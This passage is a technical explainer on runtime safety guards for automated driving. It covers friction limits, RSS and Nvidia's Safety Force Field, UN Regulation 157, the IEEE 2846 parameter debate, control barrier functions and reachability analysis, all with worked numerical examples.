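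GM Cruise's *Contextually-aware dynamic safety envelope for autonomous vehicles*, a patent document from General Motors' former driverless-car subsidiary, describes this failure in driver assistance. An engineer writes a table of permitted steering rates for the bends they expect. A driver then sets a high speed on a twistier motorway, the next curve needs steering that the table doesn't permit, and the car drifts out of its lane.

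GM Cruise's remedy is to recalculate the limits about every 100 ms. The software simulates a fault that turns the steering fully to one side, allows for the delay before the brakes act, and finds the furthest points to the left and right that the car could reach before it stops. If either point lies outside the lane, the software lowers the permitted speed and steering rate until both points fall inside it. It can therefore allow high speed with slow steering on a straight road, and low speed with fast steering on a winding one. This is a dynamic guard because the limits depend on where the lane runs, so it needs an accurate map and position, which the speed table did not. The patent describes a design and contains no test results.

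### Braking and cornering share the same grip

Tyres can push against the road only so hard, whichever way they push. The *friction coefficient* μ expresses that maximum as a fraction of the weight on the tyres. If braking is *b* and lateral acceleration is *a*, then on a level road

*b*² + *a*² ≤ (μ*g*)²,

where *g* is 9.8 m/s². On a graph of braking against cornering, the permitted combinations fill a *friction circle* of radius μ*g*. A car that uses some of its grip to corner has less left for braking, though the loss depends heavily on the surface. When a car corners at 2.5 m/s² on a road with μ of 0.9, about 8.5 m/s² remains for braking, almost all of the original 8.8. With μ at 0.3, typical of packed snow, only about 1.5 m/s² remains out of 2.9.

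As the car slows, it needs less grip to corner and can brake harder. A car taking a bend of 90 m radius at 15 m/s has a lateral acceleration of 2.5 m/s². It needs at least 46 m to stop when μ is 0.3, compared with 38 m on a straight road with the same surface. If μ were 0.9, it would need about 13 m on the bend.

Separate limits on braking and cornering do not account for this coupling. A guard that allows 3 m/s² of each also allows both at once, a combined acceleration of 4.2 m/s², which needs μ of at least 0.43. Some wet roads provide less. A simple fix is to lower both limits until their worst combination fits inside the friction circle, which at μ of 0.3 means about 2.1 m/s² each. This leaves grip unused whenever the car is only braking or only cornering. A guard that checks the combined acceleration leaves less grip unused, but it needs a rule for whether to reduce braking or steering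 when the learned driver requests too much of both.

The circle is an approximation, because weight shifts between the wheels and real tyres do not grip equally in every direction. Some vehicles reach a different limit first, such as rolling over in a turn. The Automotive Research Center at the University of Michigan simulated a military truck with this problem and built a guard that learned how much weight could safely shift from one side to the other. Staying well within the limit of grip also doesn't guarantee a good result. In two runs of one scenario in *DynLimit* (2026), a simulation benchmark for driving near that limit, the car that slid further sideways completed the task, while the other broke a geometric constraint.

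### Choosing a set of limits for the scenario

If the right limits depend on the road, weather and traffic, engineers can prepare several sets and let the software choose between them. Garikapati and Liu proposed this in 2022 as the Dynamic Control Limits Application (DCLA) strategy. *Systematic Selective Limits Application Using Decision-Making Engines to Enhance Safety* (Garikapati, Liu and Huo, 2024) extended it with a method for classifying scenarios and a cloud database of past classifications.

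In the extended design, a *feasibility checker* inside the planner makes the choice. It considers the operating environment (such as rain or darkness), the current scene (such as road shape and nearby traffic) and what the vehicle can physically do. It then assigns the scenario to one of four classes:

- Class 4, ordinary driving, has braking limits of up to 3 m/s².
- Class 3, slightly raised risk, has limits between 3 and 4 m/s².
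- Class 2, high risk, has limits between 4 and 5 m/s².
- Class 1, emergencies, has limits above 5 m/s².

The controller follows the planner's trajectory within the limits of the chosen class. A separate safety controller then checks that limits are in force and within safe operating boundaries. If either check fails, it applies a fixed set of limits stored in the vehicle. The cloud database records the class for each known scenario and serves as a backup if the classifier fails. The vehicle downloads the database before the trip, so the backup works without a connection. When a scenario fits no class, the software reports it to the database, whose maintainers periodically review such cases and add classes.

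This arrangement protects against missing or out-of-range limits, but much less against a wrong choice of class, because every class has valid limits. Garikapati and colleagues tested a classifier on 1,000 randomly generated rain scenarios, each with a rainfall rate, a vehicle speed, a friction coefficient and a time to collision. The classifier scored each scenario by its distance from the best and worst values of these inputs, weighting the inputs equally, and divided the scores into four bands.

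Some sample results in their preprint look wrong. In two scenarios with very heavy rain and speeds of about 61 and 62 mph, the classifier puts a car 2.4 s from a collision in Class 4, the gentlest, and a car 28 s from a collision in Class 3. The scoring apparently rates more time before a collision as more dangerous. In another scenario μ is 0.02, slicker than ice, and the classifier assigns Class 2, which has a braking limit of 4 to 5 m/s², although the tyres could supply only about 0.2 m/s². A range check on the limits would pass all three results.

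The classes also do not separate how hard the car needs to brake from how hard it can. One example puts a close cut-in on a snowy road in Class 1, with braking above 5 m/s², though snow with μ of 0.3 allows at most 2.9 m/s². It would be clearer to work out the available grip from the road surface, then use the level of danger to set how much of that grip the car may use.

The steering limits have a similar weakness. At 45 mph, even Class 4 permits almost 50 degrees at the steering wheel. With a common steering ratio of 15:1, the bicycle model gives a lateral acceleration of 8.7 m/s². Tyre slip would reduce that, but hardly to a comfortable level. The road tests that informed these classes included a sharp turn at a junction and a J-turn at 20 km/h, where large steering angles are normal. A guard that used these classes would still need a lower, speed-dependent cap.

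Profiles tied to the operational design domain (ODD) can be simpler. Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* describes a vehicle that carries several configurations, each with the conditions under which it is valid. Engineers complete the risk analysis for all of them during development, and the vehicle only selects one. This rules out a database that grows by itself during use, but someone has examined every profile before the car drives with it.

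One proof can cover many profiles. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved that a guard keeps a car from passing a critical point too fast. They left quantities such as maximum braking as symbols, so the same proof applies to dry and wet profiles with different numbers, provided the car can brake as hard as the profile assumes. They also let the guard brake harder than the ordinary controller, so that a comfort limit on everyday driving would not weaken an emergency stop.

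### Switching profiles while the car is moving

If a limit drops abruptly, a car that was within the old limit can already be over the new one. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a bend of 143 m radius, with a lateral acceleration of 2.8 m/s², when rain triggers a profile with a limit of 2 m/s². If the guard clips the steering immediately, the car runs wide and is 1 m off course after about 1.6 s. The car should first slow to 16.9 m/s, which takes about 1.5 s at 2 m/s², and the guard should tighten the steering limit only as the speed falls. But braking and cornering together then need up to 3.4 m/s² of grip, which a road with μ of 0.3 can't provide, so the profile has to change before the car reaches a slippery bend.

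Salvi, Weiß and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem for following distance in *Safety Implications of Runtime Adaptation to Changing Operating Conditions*. They simulated a car following another, with a safe-distance formula whose parameters changed with the operating conditions. Switching parameters abruptly could produce critical situations. Changing them gradually avoided violations of the formula during the transition and made the ride more comfortable. A gradual change must still start early enough, because if it starts when the tyres reach ice, the gap is too short throughout the transition.

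Measurement noise can also make the limits unstable. If the guard changes profile at an estimated μ of 0.5 and the estimate wavers between 0.48 and 0.52, the limits may jump back and forth several times a second. The usual solution is *hysteresis*, which means using a different threshold for each direction of change. The guard might adopt the wet profile when the estimate falls below 0.45, and return to the dry one only after the estimate has stayed above 0.55 for ten seconds (invented figures). Tightening quickly and relaxing slowly keeps most errors on the cautious side, but the car will sometimes drive slower than necessary after the road dries.

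### What each extra input costs

Adding grip to the schedule lets the car drive much faster on dry roads. Ignoring reaction time, a car that must stop within the 60 m it can see ahead can travel at 32.5 m/s if the friction coefficient μ is 0.9, but only 18.8 m/s if μ is 0.3. A single profile for all weather would have to use the lower speed all year. With separate profiles, however, a guard that misclassifies snow as dry asphalt would allow the higher speed, from which the car needs 180 m to stop, three times the distance it can see.

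Even the speed input can be wrong. In the Prius experiment in the previous section, a false report of 5 mph allowed the torque meant for parking at motorway speed. If a table of speed-based limits received 10 m/s when the car was travelling at 30 m/s, it would permit the 4.6° of steering shown in the first table above. A fixed cap is too crude to be useful at every speed, but a faulty sensor cannot raise it.

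The amount of testing also grows quickly with each added condition. Three bands of grip, three of visibility and two of vehicle load make 18 profiles and 306 possible switches between them. A condition should therefore be included only if it permits driving that people need, and one that the car can't measure reliably probably belongs in the ODD instead. A service that doesn't operate in snow can omit a snow profile but still needs a way to detect that snow has started.

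When an input is missing or doubtful, the guard needs a default. *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of slowing the vehicle when an assumption about the environment fails. Assuming poor grip is cautious when setting speed and following distance, but it can be dangerous when limiting braking. A guard that assumes μ of 0.3 and caps braking at 2.9 m/s² triples the stopping distance on a dry road. A better default is to assume poor grip when setting speed but permit full braking in an emergency, with the ABS adjusting brake force to the available grip.

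## Guards based on safe distance

To stop a car from driving into a stationary lorry, a guard has to measure the distance to the lorry and compare it with the car's stopping distance. In moving traffic the comparison is harder, because the distance needed depends on what other drivers do next. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules for this comparison called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules turn common-sense advice, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas that a computer can check at every time step.

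### The gap behind another car

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and the leader brakes hard. The follower takes some time to respond, and may be accelerating until it does. Then it brakes until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars don't touch at any point. With *v* for the follower's speed and *u* for the leader's, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

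or zero if the result is negative. The figures below are for two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

- *vρ* is the distance the follower covers at its original speed during the response time ρ, which has to include sensing, computing and the delay before the brakes act. With ρ at 0.5 s, this is 10 m.
- ½*aρ*² is the extra distance if the follower accelerates at *a* throughout the response. At 2 m/s² it adds 0.25 m.
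- (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) is the follower's braking distance from its new speed of 21 m/s. The rate *b* is the least braking the follower commits to, so it must be able to brake at least that hard. At 4 m/s² the distance is 55.1 m.
- *u*²/(2*B*) is the distance the leader covers while braking at *B*, the hardest braking the follower allows for. At 8 m/s² it is 25 m, and the formula subtracts it because the leader doesn't stop on the spot.

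The total is 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. If the follower commits to braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 27.6 m and the safe gap to 12.8 m, about a third of the original. Raising the response time to one second, with the other original values unchanged, increases the safe gap from 40.4 m to 56.5 m. For a stationary lorry the last term is zero, and a follower travelling at 30 m/s needs a safe distance of about 135 m under the original values.

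The formula checks only that the cars are apart at the start and after both have stopped. The proof that this is enough assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. If a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that manages only 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the car closes in by about 1.9 m before its speed drops below the lorry's, so it would hit the lorry from any smaller gap. Engineers who use such values also need to check that the vehicles stay apart between the start and the stop.

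### The proper response and why it works

When the gap becomes unsafe, the follower must make what RSS calls the *proper response*. It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it must not move off. The leader only has to avoid braking harder than *B*.

The RSS rules convert easily into a guard on a learned driver. For each nearby vehicle, the guard calculates the highest acceleration the rules permit. It then allows the learned driver's requested acceleration only if it is no higher than the lowest of these limits. An acceleration that meets the lowest limit meets all the others, so the limits cannot conflict, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules partly for this reason. If RSS also required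 a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The safety argument is an induction. A car starts driving only when its gap to the leader is safe. Before it could hit the leader, the gap would have to shrink to the safe distance, and at that moment the car still has exactly the room the formula allows for. If it then makes the proper response, it either stops without touching the leader or returns to a safe gap, where the same reasoning applies again. The guard therefore never has to predict further ahead than one complete stop, however long the journey.

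*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a version of this proof for the single-lane rules in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. It also describes Python code derived from the verified model, with monitors that report when simulated cars violate the model's assumptions.

### Sideways distance and cut-ins

The sideways rule follows the same pattern. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until their lateral speed is zero, when they must still be at least a small margin μ apart. Cars always sway a little in their lanes, so RSS treats a car as having no lateral speed if it returns to its position without straying more than half of μ.

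In the example from the section on fixed limits, two cars drive side by side 1.7 m apart until one misreads worn paint and drifts towards the other. As illustrative values, the response time is 0.5 s, lateral acceleration and lateral braking are both 1 m/s², and μ is 0.2 m. The cars need only 0.7 m between them when driving straight, but the drift makes the gap unsafe after about 0.7 s. Even if the guard uses its whole response time, the drifting car stops moving sideways 0.45 m from the other car. With fixed limits alone, the cars touched after 1.9 s.

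*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) restates the rule that a situation is dangerous only when both the longitudinal and the lateral distance are too short. One short distance is not enough, because cars often drive level with each other in neighbouring lanes or one behind the other in the same lane. When both distances are too short, the cars must respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. For two cars side by side, this means reducing their sideways speed, and for one behind the other, it means slowing down.

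This also determines who must act first in a cut-in. If a car swerves into a gap that is too short, the lateral distance is the last to become unsafe, so the car cutting in must stop moving across. If it continues, the car behind must still brake or steer away if it can avoid the collision without breaking its duties to anyone else.

At junctions, RSS adds right-of-way rules. A car on the priority road may continue as long as the other car can stop before entering. If the other car is already stuck in the junction, the car with priority must brake for it, even on a green light. Hidden road users are harder to handle, because assuming the worst possible vehicle behind every building would make a car drive far too cautiously. Here too, engineers have to decide what is reasonable to expect.

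### What RSS promises

RSS promises that a car will not cause a crash under its assumptions, which is a weaker claim than that the car will never crash. In the words of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the car should "never be part of the cause of an accident". The promise holds only if:

- the car measures positions and speeds correctly and its hardware works;
- it can respond within ρ and then brake at *b* or harder;
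- the leader brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse into it.

If every road user also follows the rules, there are no collisions, a condition the paper calls "utopia". In real traffic, some road users break the rules, and a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't guarantee that it will avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it or fails to brake.

A car can follow RSS and still hit someone, as one of Mobileye's own examples shows. A pedestrian waits at a crossing on a red light while a car approaches on green. The car is allowed to assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them but is not responsible under RSS. Most human drivers would also be found not responsible, but "provably safe" here is a claim about responsibility, and anyone who reads it as a claim about casualties will be misled.

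RSS is also one interpretation of the legal *duty of care*, the obligation to take reasonable care when an action could harm others, and a court need not accept that interpretation. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that under RSS, whoever departs from the proper response is to blame, which gives odd results when the departure helped other road users. This objection weakens the case for using RSS to judge past crashes more than the case for using it as a guard. A guard needs rules that keep cars apart, and the RSS rules could do that even if a court would assign blame differently.

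### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a related method from the chip company Nvidia. It gives every road user a *safety procedure*. For a car, this means braking at least as hard as a set schedule requires while stopping its sideways movement. On a motorway, the car does this by lining up with its lane. Where there are no clear lanes, it can drive straight on or hold its current turning circle. For a pedestrian who hasn't noticed the car, the procedure is to run in any direction as fast as they can. The mathematics still works with this procedure, and the car keeps well clear of the pedestrian.

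The method then works out where each road user could be at each future moment if it braked at least as hard as its safety schedule requires, up to the hardest braking possible. These places and times form the user's *claimed set*. On a diagram with time as the vertical axis, the claimed set of a parked car is an upright column, and that of a moving car is a curved volume that becomes a column where the car stops.

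The rule requires each road user to carry out its safety procedure, or do something that reduces the overlap at least as well, before its claimed set intersects another's and for as long as the two overlap. Two oncoming cars must both brake once their stopping distances add up to the gap between them. When one car follows another, only the follower has to act, because braking by the leader would not reduce the overlap. A car's claimed set does not grow while the car carries out its safety procedure, so if both cars start in time, their sets never intersect and the cars do not collide.

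NVIDIA's documentation describes a software module that predicts whether a road user will still collide with the car after everyone has carried out their safety procedures. Each predicted collision produces a constraint on steering and acceleration, and the module corrects any command that violates one. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* shows these constraints on a graph of steering against acceleration, with safe commands in green and unsafe ones in red. During a close cut-in, for example, the car on the left may have to brake and avoid steering right, but can still steer left.

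The two methods are similar. With the earlier values and no delay, a follower at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop and the leader needs 25 m, so Nvidia's constraint takes effect at a gap of 25 m. RSS requires a gap of 40.4 m. The 15.4 m difference comes entirely from the response time, which RSS includes in its formula. Nistér and colleagues leave each road user to allow for its own delay. A guard that ignored this delay would brake too late, so a real car would need a similar gap under either method.

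RSS and Nvidia's method differ more when cars meet at an angle. In a traffic jam, a driver often edges diagonally into the next lane before there is a full gap in either direction. Nistér and colleagues argue that a rule with separate longitudinal and lateral distances can't permit this, whereas claimed sets treat both directions together. The criticism is fair for the lane-based rules in RSS, but RSS has another version for car parks and other places without lanes, which also compares sets of possible paths. RSS also includes right of way in its rules, while Nvidia keeps it out of the collision check. This makes Nvidia's check simpler, but another part of the software must then make sure that the car gives way.

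Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, who co-wrote the RSS paper, accused Nvidia of copying RSS, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*.

### Safety cages, an early test with neural networks

A proof about braking distances doesn't show that a guard works well alongside a neural network. In 2019, a team from the University of Surrey and Jaguar Land Rover, including Kuutti and Bowden, tested a simpler guard of this kind in a driving simulator (*Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*).

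One such guard, called a *safety cage*, uses two measures of danger. *Time headway* is the gap to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. *Time to collision* is the gap divided by the difference in speed between the cars. Each can detect danger that the other misses. For example, if two cars are 20 m apart and both travel at 20 m/s, time to collision is undefined because the gap isn't closing, but the headway of one second shows that the following car is too close if the leader brakes. The cage sets a minimum brake-pedal value for each level of danger and applies it whenever the network brakes less than that.

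The team trained two networks on two hours of simulated motorway driving on dry roads, with no emergency stops. One had three layers of 50 artificial neurons. They made the other weak, with a single layer of ten, so that the cage would have mistakes to catch. The tests added slippery roads and a lead vehicle that braked at 3 to 6 m/s² about once an hour.

| Network, over 10 hours of driving | Collisions | Cage interventions | Shortest headway |
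|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no cage | 6 | – | 0 s |
| Weak, with cage | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| Weak, retrained on the cage's corrections | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |
| Larger network, with cage | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |

Without the cage, the weak network began to brake when the lead vehicle did, but then received inputs unlike any in its training and accelerated into that vehicle. The cage prevented the collision with 360 interventions that lasted 14.4 s in total, or 0.04 per cent of the driving time. In these tests, neither network triggered the cage during ordinary driving.

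This is encouraging, but the ten hours included only about ten emergency stops. With no collisions in ten attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as one in four at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The team also tuned the danger thresholds to avoid collisions while keeping interventions low, and no proof like that of RSS covers situations outside the tests. The experiment shows that a simple guard can prevent a bad network from causing collisions, but it provides little evidence about the rare errors of a good one, because the larger network never needed the cage.

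### A legal following distance

Regulators have also written safe-distance rules. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over from the driver on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and return control when they reach their limits. Its 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front, and this gap increases with speed. The last column of the table gives the RSS distance for two cars travelling at the same speed, calculated from the first set of values above.

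| Speed | Minimum time gap for cars | Minimum distance | RSS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 2.9 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 6.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 16.4 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 30.2 m |

The distances are close, though that may be chance. Buses and heavier goods vehicles must leave more room, 40 m at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car must keep the minimum distance required by law in the country where it is driving.

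When another car shortens the gap, the legal rule requires a milder response than RSS does. The system must restore the distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. It must also avoid amplifying a slowdown for the traffic behind.

The regulation requires the system to avoid certain collisions as well as keep the minimum distance. For example, it must not hit a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance. This is stricter than RSS, which lets the follower assume a limit on the leader's braking. To avoid a leader that brakes at 10 m/s², a car following at 60 km/h and the minimum distance, with a half-second delay, must brake at about 4.3 m/s², which most cars can do easily on a dry road.

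For cut-ins, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

*w*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s,

where *w* is the speed difference in m/s. At that threshold, the gap is just long enough for the car to slow to the other vehicle's speed by braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 s. For a car closing at 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The duty applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. In more sudden cut-ins, the United Nations accepts that the system may not manage to avoid the collision, but forbids it to switch off or to change its control strategy unreasonably. Like RSS, the regulation separates crashes that the car must prevent from crashes that it may not be able to.

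### The dispute over parameters

The RSS formula is simple, and most of the argument about it concerns its inputs. In the table below, both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and only the two braking rates vary. The last column is calculated for a lane in which every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the safe gap.

| Follower's braking | Leader's hardest braking | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
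|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | unlimited | 65 m | 1,020 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 15 m | 3,530 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 13 m | 4,040 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour, so the most cautious values would halve its traffic. Those values might not even produce the intended gaps, because other drivers would keep moving into a 65 m space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A car that allows for unlimited braking by the leader has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary.

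Engineers can instead fit the values to recordings of how people really drive, but the guarantee depends on the hardest braking the leader is capable of, and recordings mostly show ordinary braking. Suppose recordings show that drivers seldom brake harder than 4 m/s², and engineers use that figure for the leader. The safe gap falls from 40 m to 15 m. If a leader then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 4, the follower hits it with a speed difference of nearly 12 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the leader would brake no harder than 4 m/s² was false.

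In practice the follower might still avoid a collision. If its brakes can deliver 8 m/s², it needs only 13 m and stops in time. The worst case also assumes that the leader has excellent grip and the follower has poor grip, though vehicles on the same stretch of road usually have similar grip. Worn tyres or a heavy load can still make their grip differ, so engineers shouldn't count on this.

Research on calibration supports both complaints. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites three studies from 2020 and 2021 that fitted parameters to recorded driving, and concludes that values matching the average driver may be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. It proposes adjusting the safety limits to the surroundings with a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text. That could recover a lot of traffic flow, but it makes the guard depend on another learned system.

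*SafeCast* (2025) estimates acceleration and braking limits from the past movements of nearby vehicles, partly to avoid excessive caution. It uses these estimates to forecast traffic, for which typical behaviour is a sensible guide. The same estimates would be much riskier in a guard, because a car that has braked gently for the last few seconds may be about to brake hard. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, also relaxes the RSS distances, but describes their caution as desirable when the aim is a guarantee for real driving.

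In the table, raising the follower's own braking from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the gap from 40 m to 22 m without assuming anything new about other drivers. This seems a better way to shorten gaps, because makers can test their own brakes and response times and set separate values for wet or icy roads, but they can't control the car in front. However, a car that brakes harder is more likely to surprise the driver behind it.

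### Where the IEEE standard stands

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters because they determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. The closest thing to a common agreement is IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from IEEE, an international engineering association. Tom's Hardware reported that RSS was the standard's starting point, and IEEE (2021) recorded that the working group had also reviewed Nvidia's Safety Force Field and other models. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active and gives its publication date as April 2022.

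The standard sets out the minimum that a safety model must assume about other road users in several traffic scenarios. The assumptions cover factors such as speed, heading, braking capability and response time, and are based on what is reasonably foreseeable. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates this with the question of whether a driver passing a pedestrian would allow for the pedestrian jumping into the road at any moment, or would rely on experience of what pedestrians do.

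According to IEEE (2026), the group responsible for the standard has recently published an amendment, 2846a, that adds scenarios and kinds of road user. It has also published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to apply the original standard, including how to find suitable values for the assumptions. The group's eight active voting members in May 2026 included Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox, but not Mobileye.

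The standard does not settle much of the dispute. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement of the assumptions to regulators or manufacturers. The IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard has no procedure for testing conformity and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe together.

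For example, one maker might assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², while another builds a car that brakes at 8 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the first maker's car follows the second's at 20 m/s with a gap of 32 m, but it needs 40 m. If the car ahead makes an emergency stop and the first maker's car brakes at only the 4 m/s² it commits to, the two collide.

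## Guards that predict the vehicle's future states

The RSS distance formula assumes that a car avoids danger by braking in a straight line. On ice, braking may not work, and at motorway speed, swerving into an empty lane can still avoid a collision long after it is too late to stop. A more general guard accepts a command only if the car will still have a safe manoeuvre available in its next state. The methods for checking this differ mainly in how they find that manoeuvre and what they assume about other road users.

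### The safe set

A car's *state* consists of the quantities that determine where it can go next, such as its position, heading, speed and steering angle. The *safe set* contains every state from which some available sequence of commands keeps the car safe, under stated assumptions about the car, the road and other traffic. A car inside the safe set always has at least one command that keeps it inside. If the guard allows only such commands, the car stays safe indefinitely, by the same induction that supports RSS.

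A guard that checks only for a collision now, or at the next time step, acts too late. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s with brakes that deliver 6 m/s² needs 18.75 m to stop. If it is 10 m from a wall, it hasn't collided yet, but it will hit the wall at about 10 m/s even under full braking. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, call this an *inevitable collision state*. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, adds that a robot's orientation and the approach of a moving object can cause such a state, as well as speed.

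The size of the safe set depends on which manoeuvres the car can use. Suppose it can also avoid the obstacle by moving 2 m sideways into an empty lane, with a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s². That takes about 0.8 s, ignoring the time needed to build up the acceleration. At 30 m/s, the car travels about 24 m while swerving but needs 75 m to stop. At 5 m/s, it needs about 4 m to swerve and 2 m to stop. A guard that considers only braking would therefore treat many recoverable states at motorway speed as unrecoverable.

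A guard can use a smaller set than the true safe set and still be safe, provided that some available command always keeps the car inside the smaller set. Such a guard intervenes earlier than necessary. Engineers constantly rely on smaller sets because the true safe set of a real car in traffic is very hard to calculate.

### A barrier function for braking

A *control barrier function* (CBF) turns a safe set into a limit on the next command. It is a number *h*, calculated from the car's state, that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is

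*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the speed and *b* is the available braking. So *h* is the distance the car would have to spare if it braked fully now. The guard requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

with α a positive constant. The distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *a*, the commanded acceleration, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*. Substituting this and rearranging gives a limit on the command:

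*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

At 15 m/s, with *b* at 6 m/s² and α at 0.5 per second, the car has 31.25 m to spare when the obstacle is 50 m away, and the guard permits acceleration of up to 0.25 m/s². At 30 m, the spare distance is 11.25 m and the limit is −3.75 m/s², so the learned driver must brake at least that hard. At 18.75 m, the spare distance is zero and the guard requires braking at the full 6 m/s².

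The condition lets *h* shrink only in proportion to its current value, so the spare distance can approach zero but never cross it. The guard also never requires more braking than the car has, since the limit reaches −*b* only when *h* is zero. Under the definition in *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026), a function is a CBF only if every state in the set has an available command that satisfies the condition. Plain distance, *h* = *d*, does not qualify because its rate of change is −*v* whatever the acceleration. For example, a car at 15 m/s and 10 m from the wall has no command that would satisfy the condition.

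The constant α sets how early the guard acts. The table gives the highest permitted acceleration, in m/s², for a car at 15 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.25 | 6.5 | 19 |
| 30 m | −3.75 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 20 m | −5.75 | −5.5 | −5 |
| 18.75 m | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The guard begins to require braking when the spare distance falls to *v*/α. At that point, the car could hold its speed for another 1/α seconds before its last chance to stop. With α at 0.5, the guard intervenes two seconds before that last chance, 48.75 m from the obstacle. With α at 2, it intervenes half a second before, at 26.25 m. If the learned driver never brakes, the guard's braking peaks at about 3.5 m/s² with α at 0.5 and 5.8 m/s² with α at 2. A low α gives a smoother stop but more false interventions. A high α leaves less room for actuator delay and the gaps between updates,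 which the derivation ignores.

If the leader is moving at speed *u* and brakes no harder than *B*, the spare distance becomes *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) + *u*²/(2*B*), which is the RSS formula without the response time. In the worst case, when the leader brakes at *B*, the limit on *a* has the same form as for a stationary obstacle. Suppose a car is 30 m behind a leader that can brake at 8 m/s², and both are travelling at 15 m/s. The car must brake at 0.9 m/s², compared with 3.75 m/s² for a stationary obstacle.

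Engineers do almost all the work before the car drives, when they derive *h* and prove that it is a valid barrier function. During driving, the guard evaluates a formula or, for several commands at once, solves a small optimisation that finds the permitted command closest to the proposal. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind *h*. If a wet road halves the maximum braking to 3 m/s², a car at 15 m/s must start to brake fully 37.5 m from the obstacle. The guard with α at 0.5 requires only 2.25 m/s² there, so the car hits the obstacle. Nobody has a general method for finding a barrier function for a car that steers, slides and has limited brakes, which also makes the approach hard to extend.

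### Calculating the whole safe set

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* replaces the hand derivation with a numerical one. Engineers lay a grid over all the states that matter and give each state a value, at first its present safety margin, such as the distance to the obstacle. A computer then works backwards in time. At each step, it replaces the value *V* of a state *x* with

min{ margin at *x*, best over commands of the worst over disturbances of *V*(next state) }.

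After enough steps, *V* is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it drives as well as possible while everything outside its control goes as badly as possible. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. For the car 10 m from the wall at 15 m/s, *V* starts at 10 m and falls to −8.75 m, because the car needs 18.75 m to stop. This final *V* is the same as *h* in the braking example, which is a Hamilton–Jacobi value simple enough to derive by hand.

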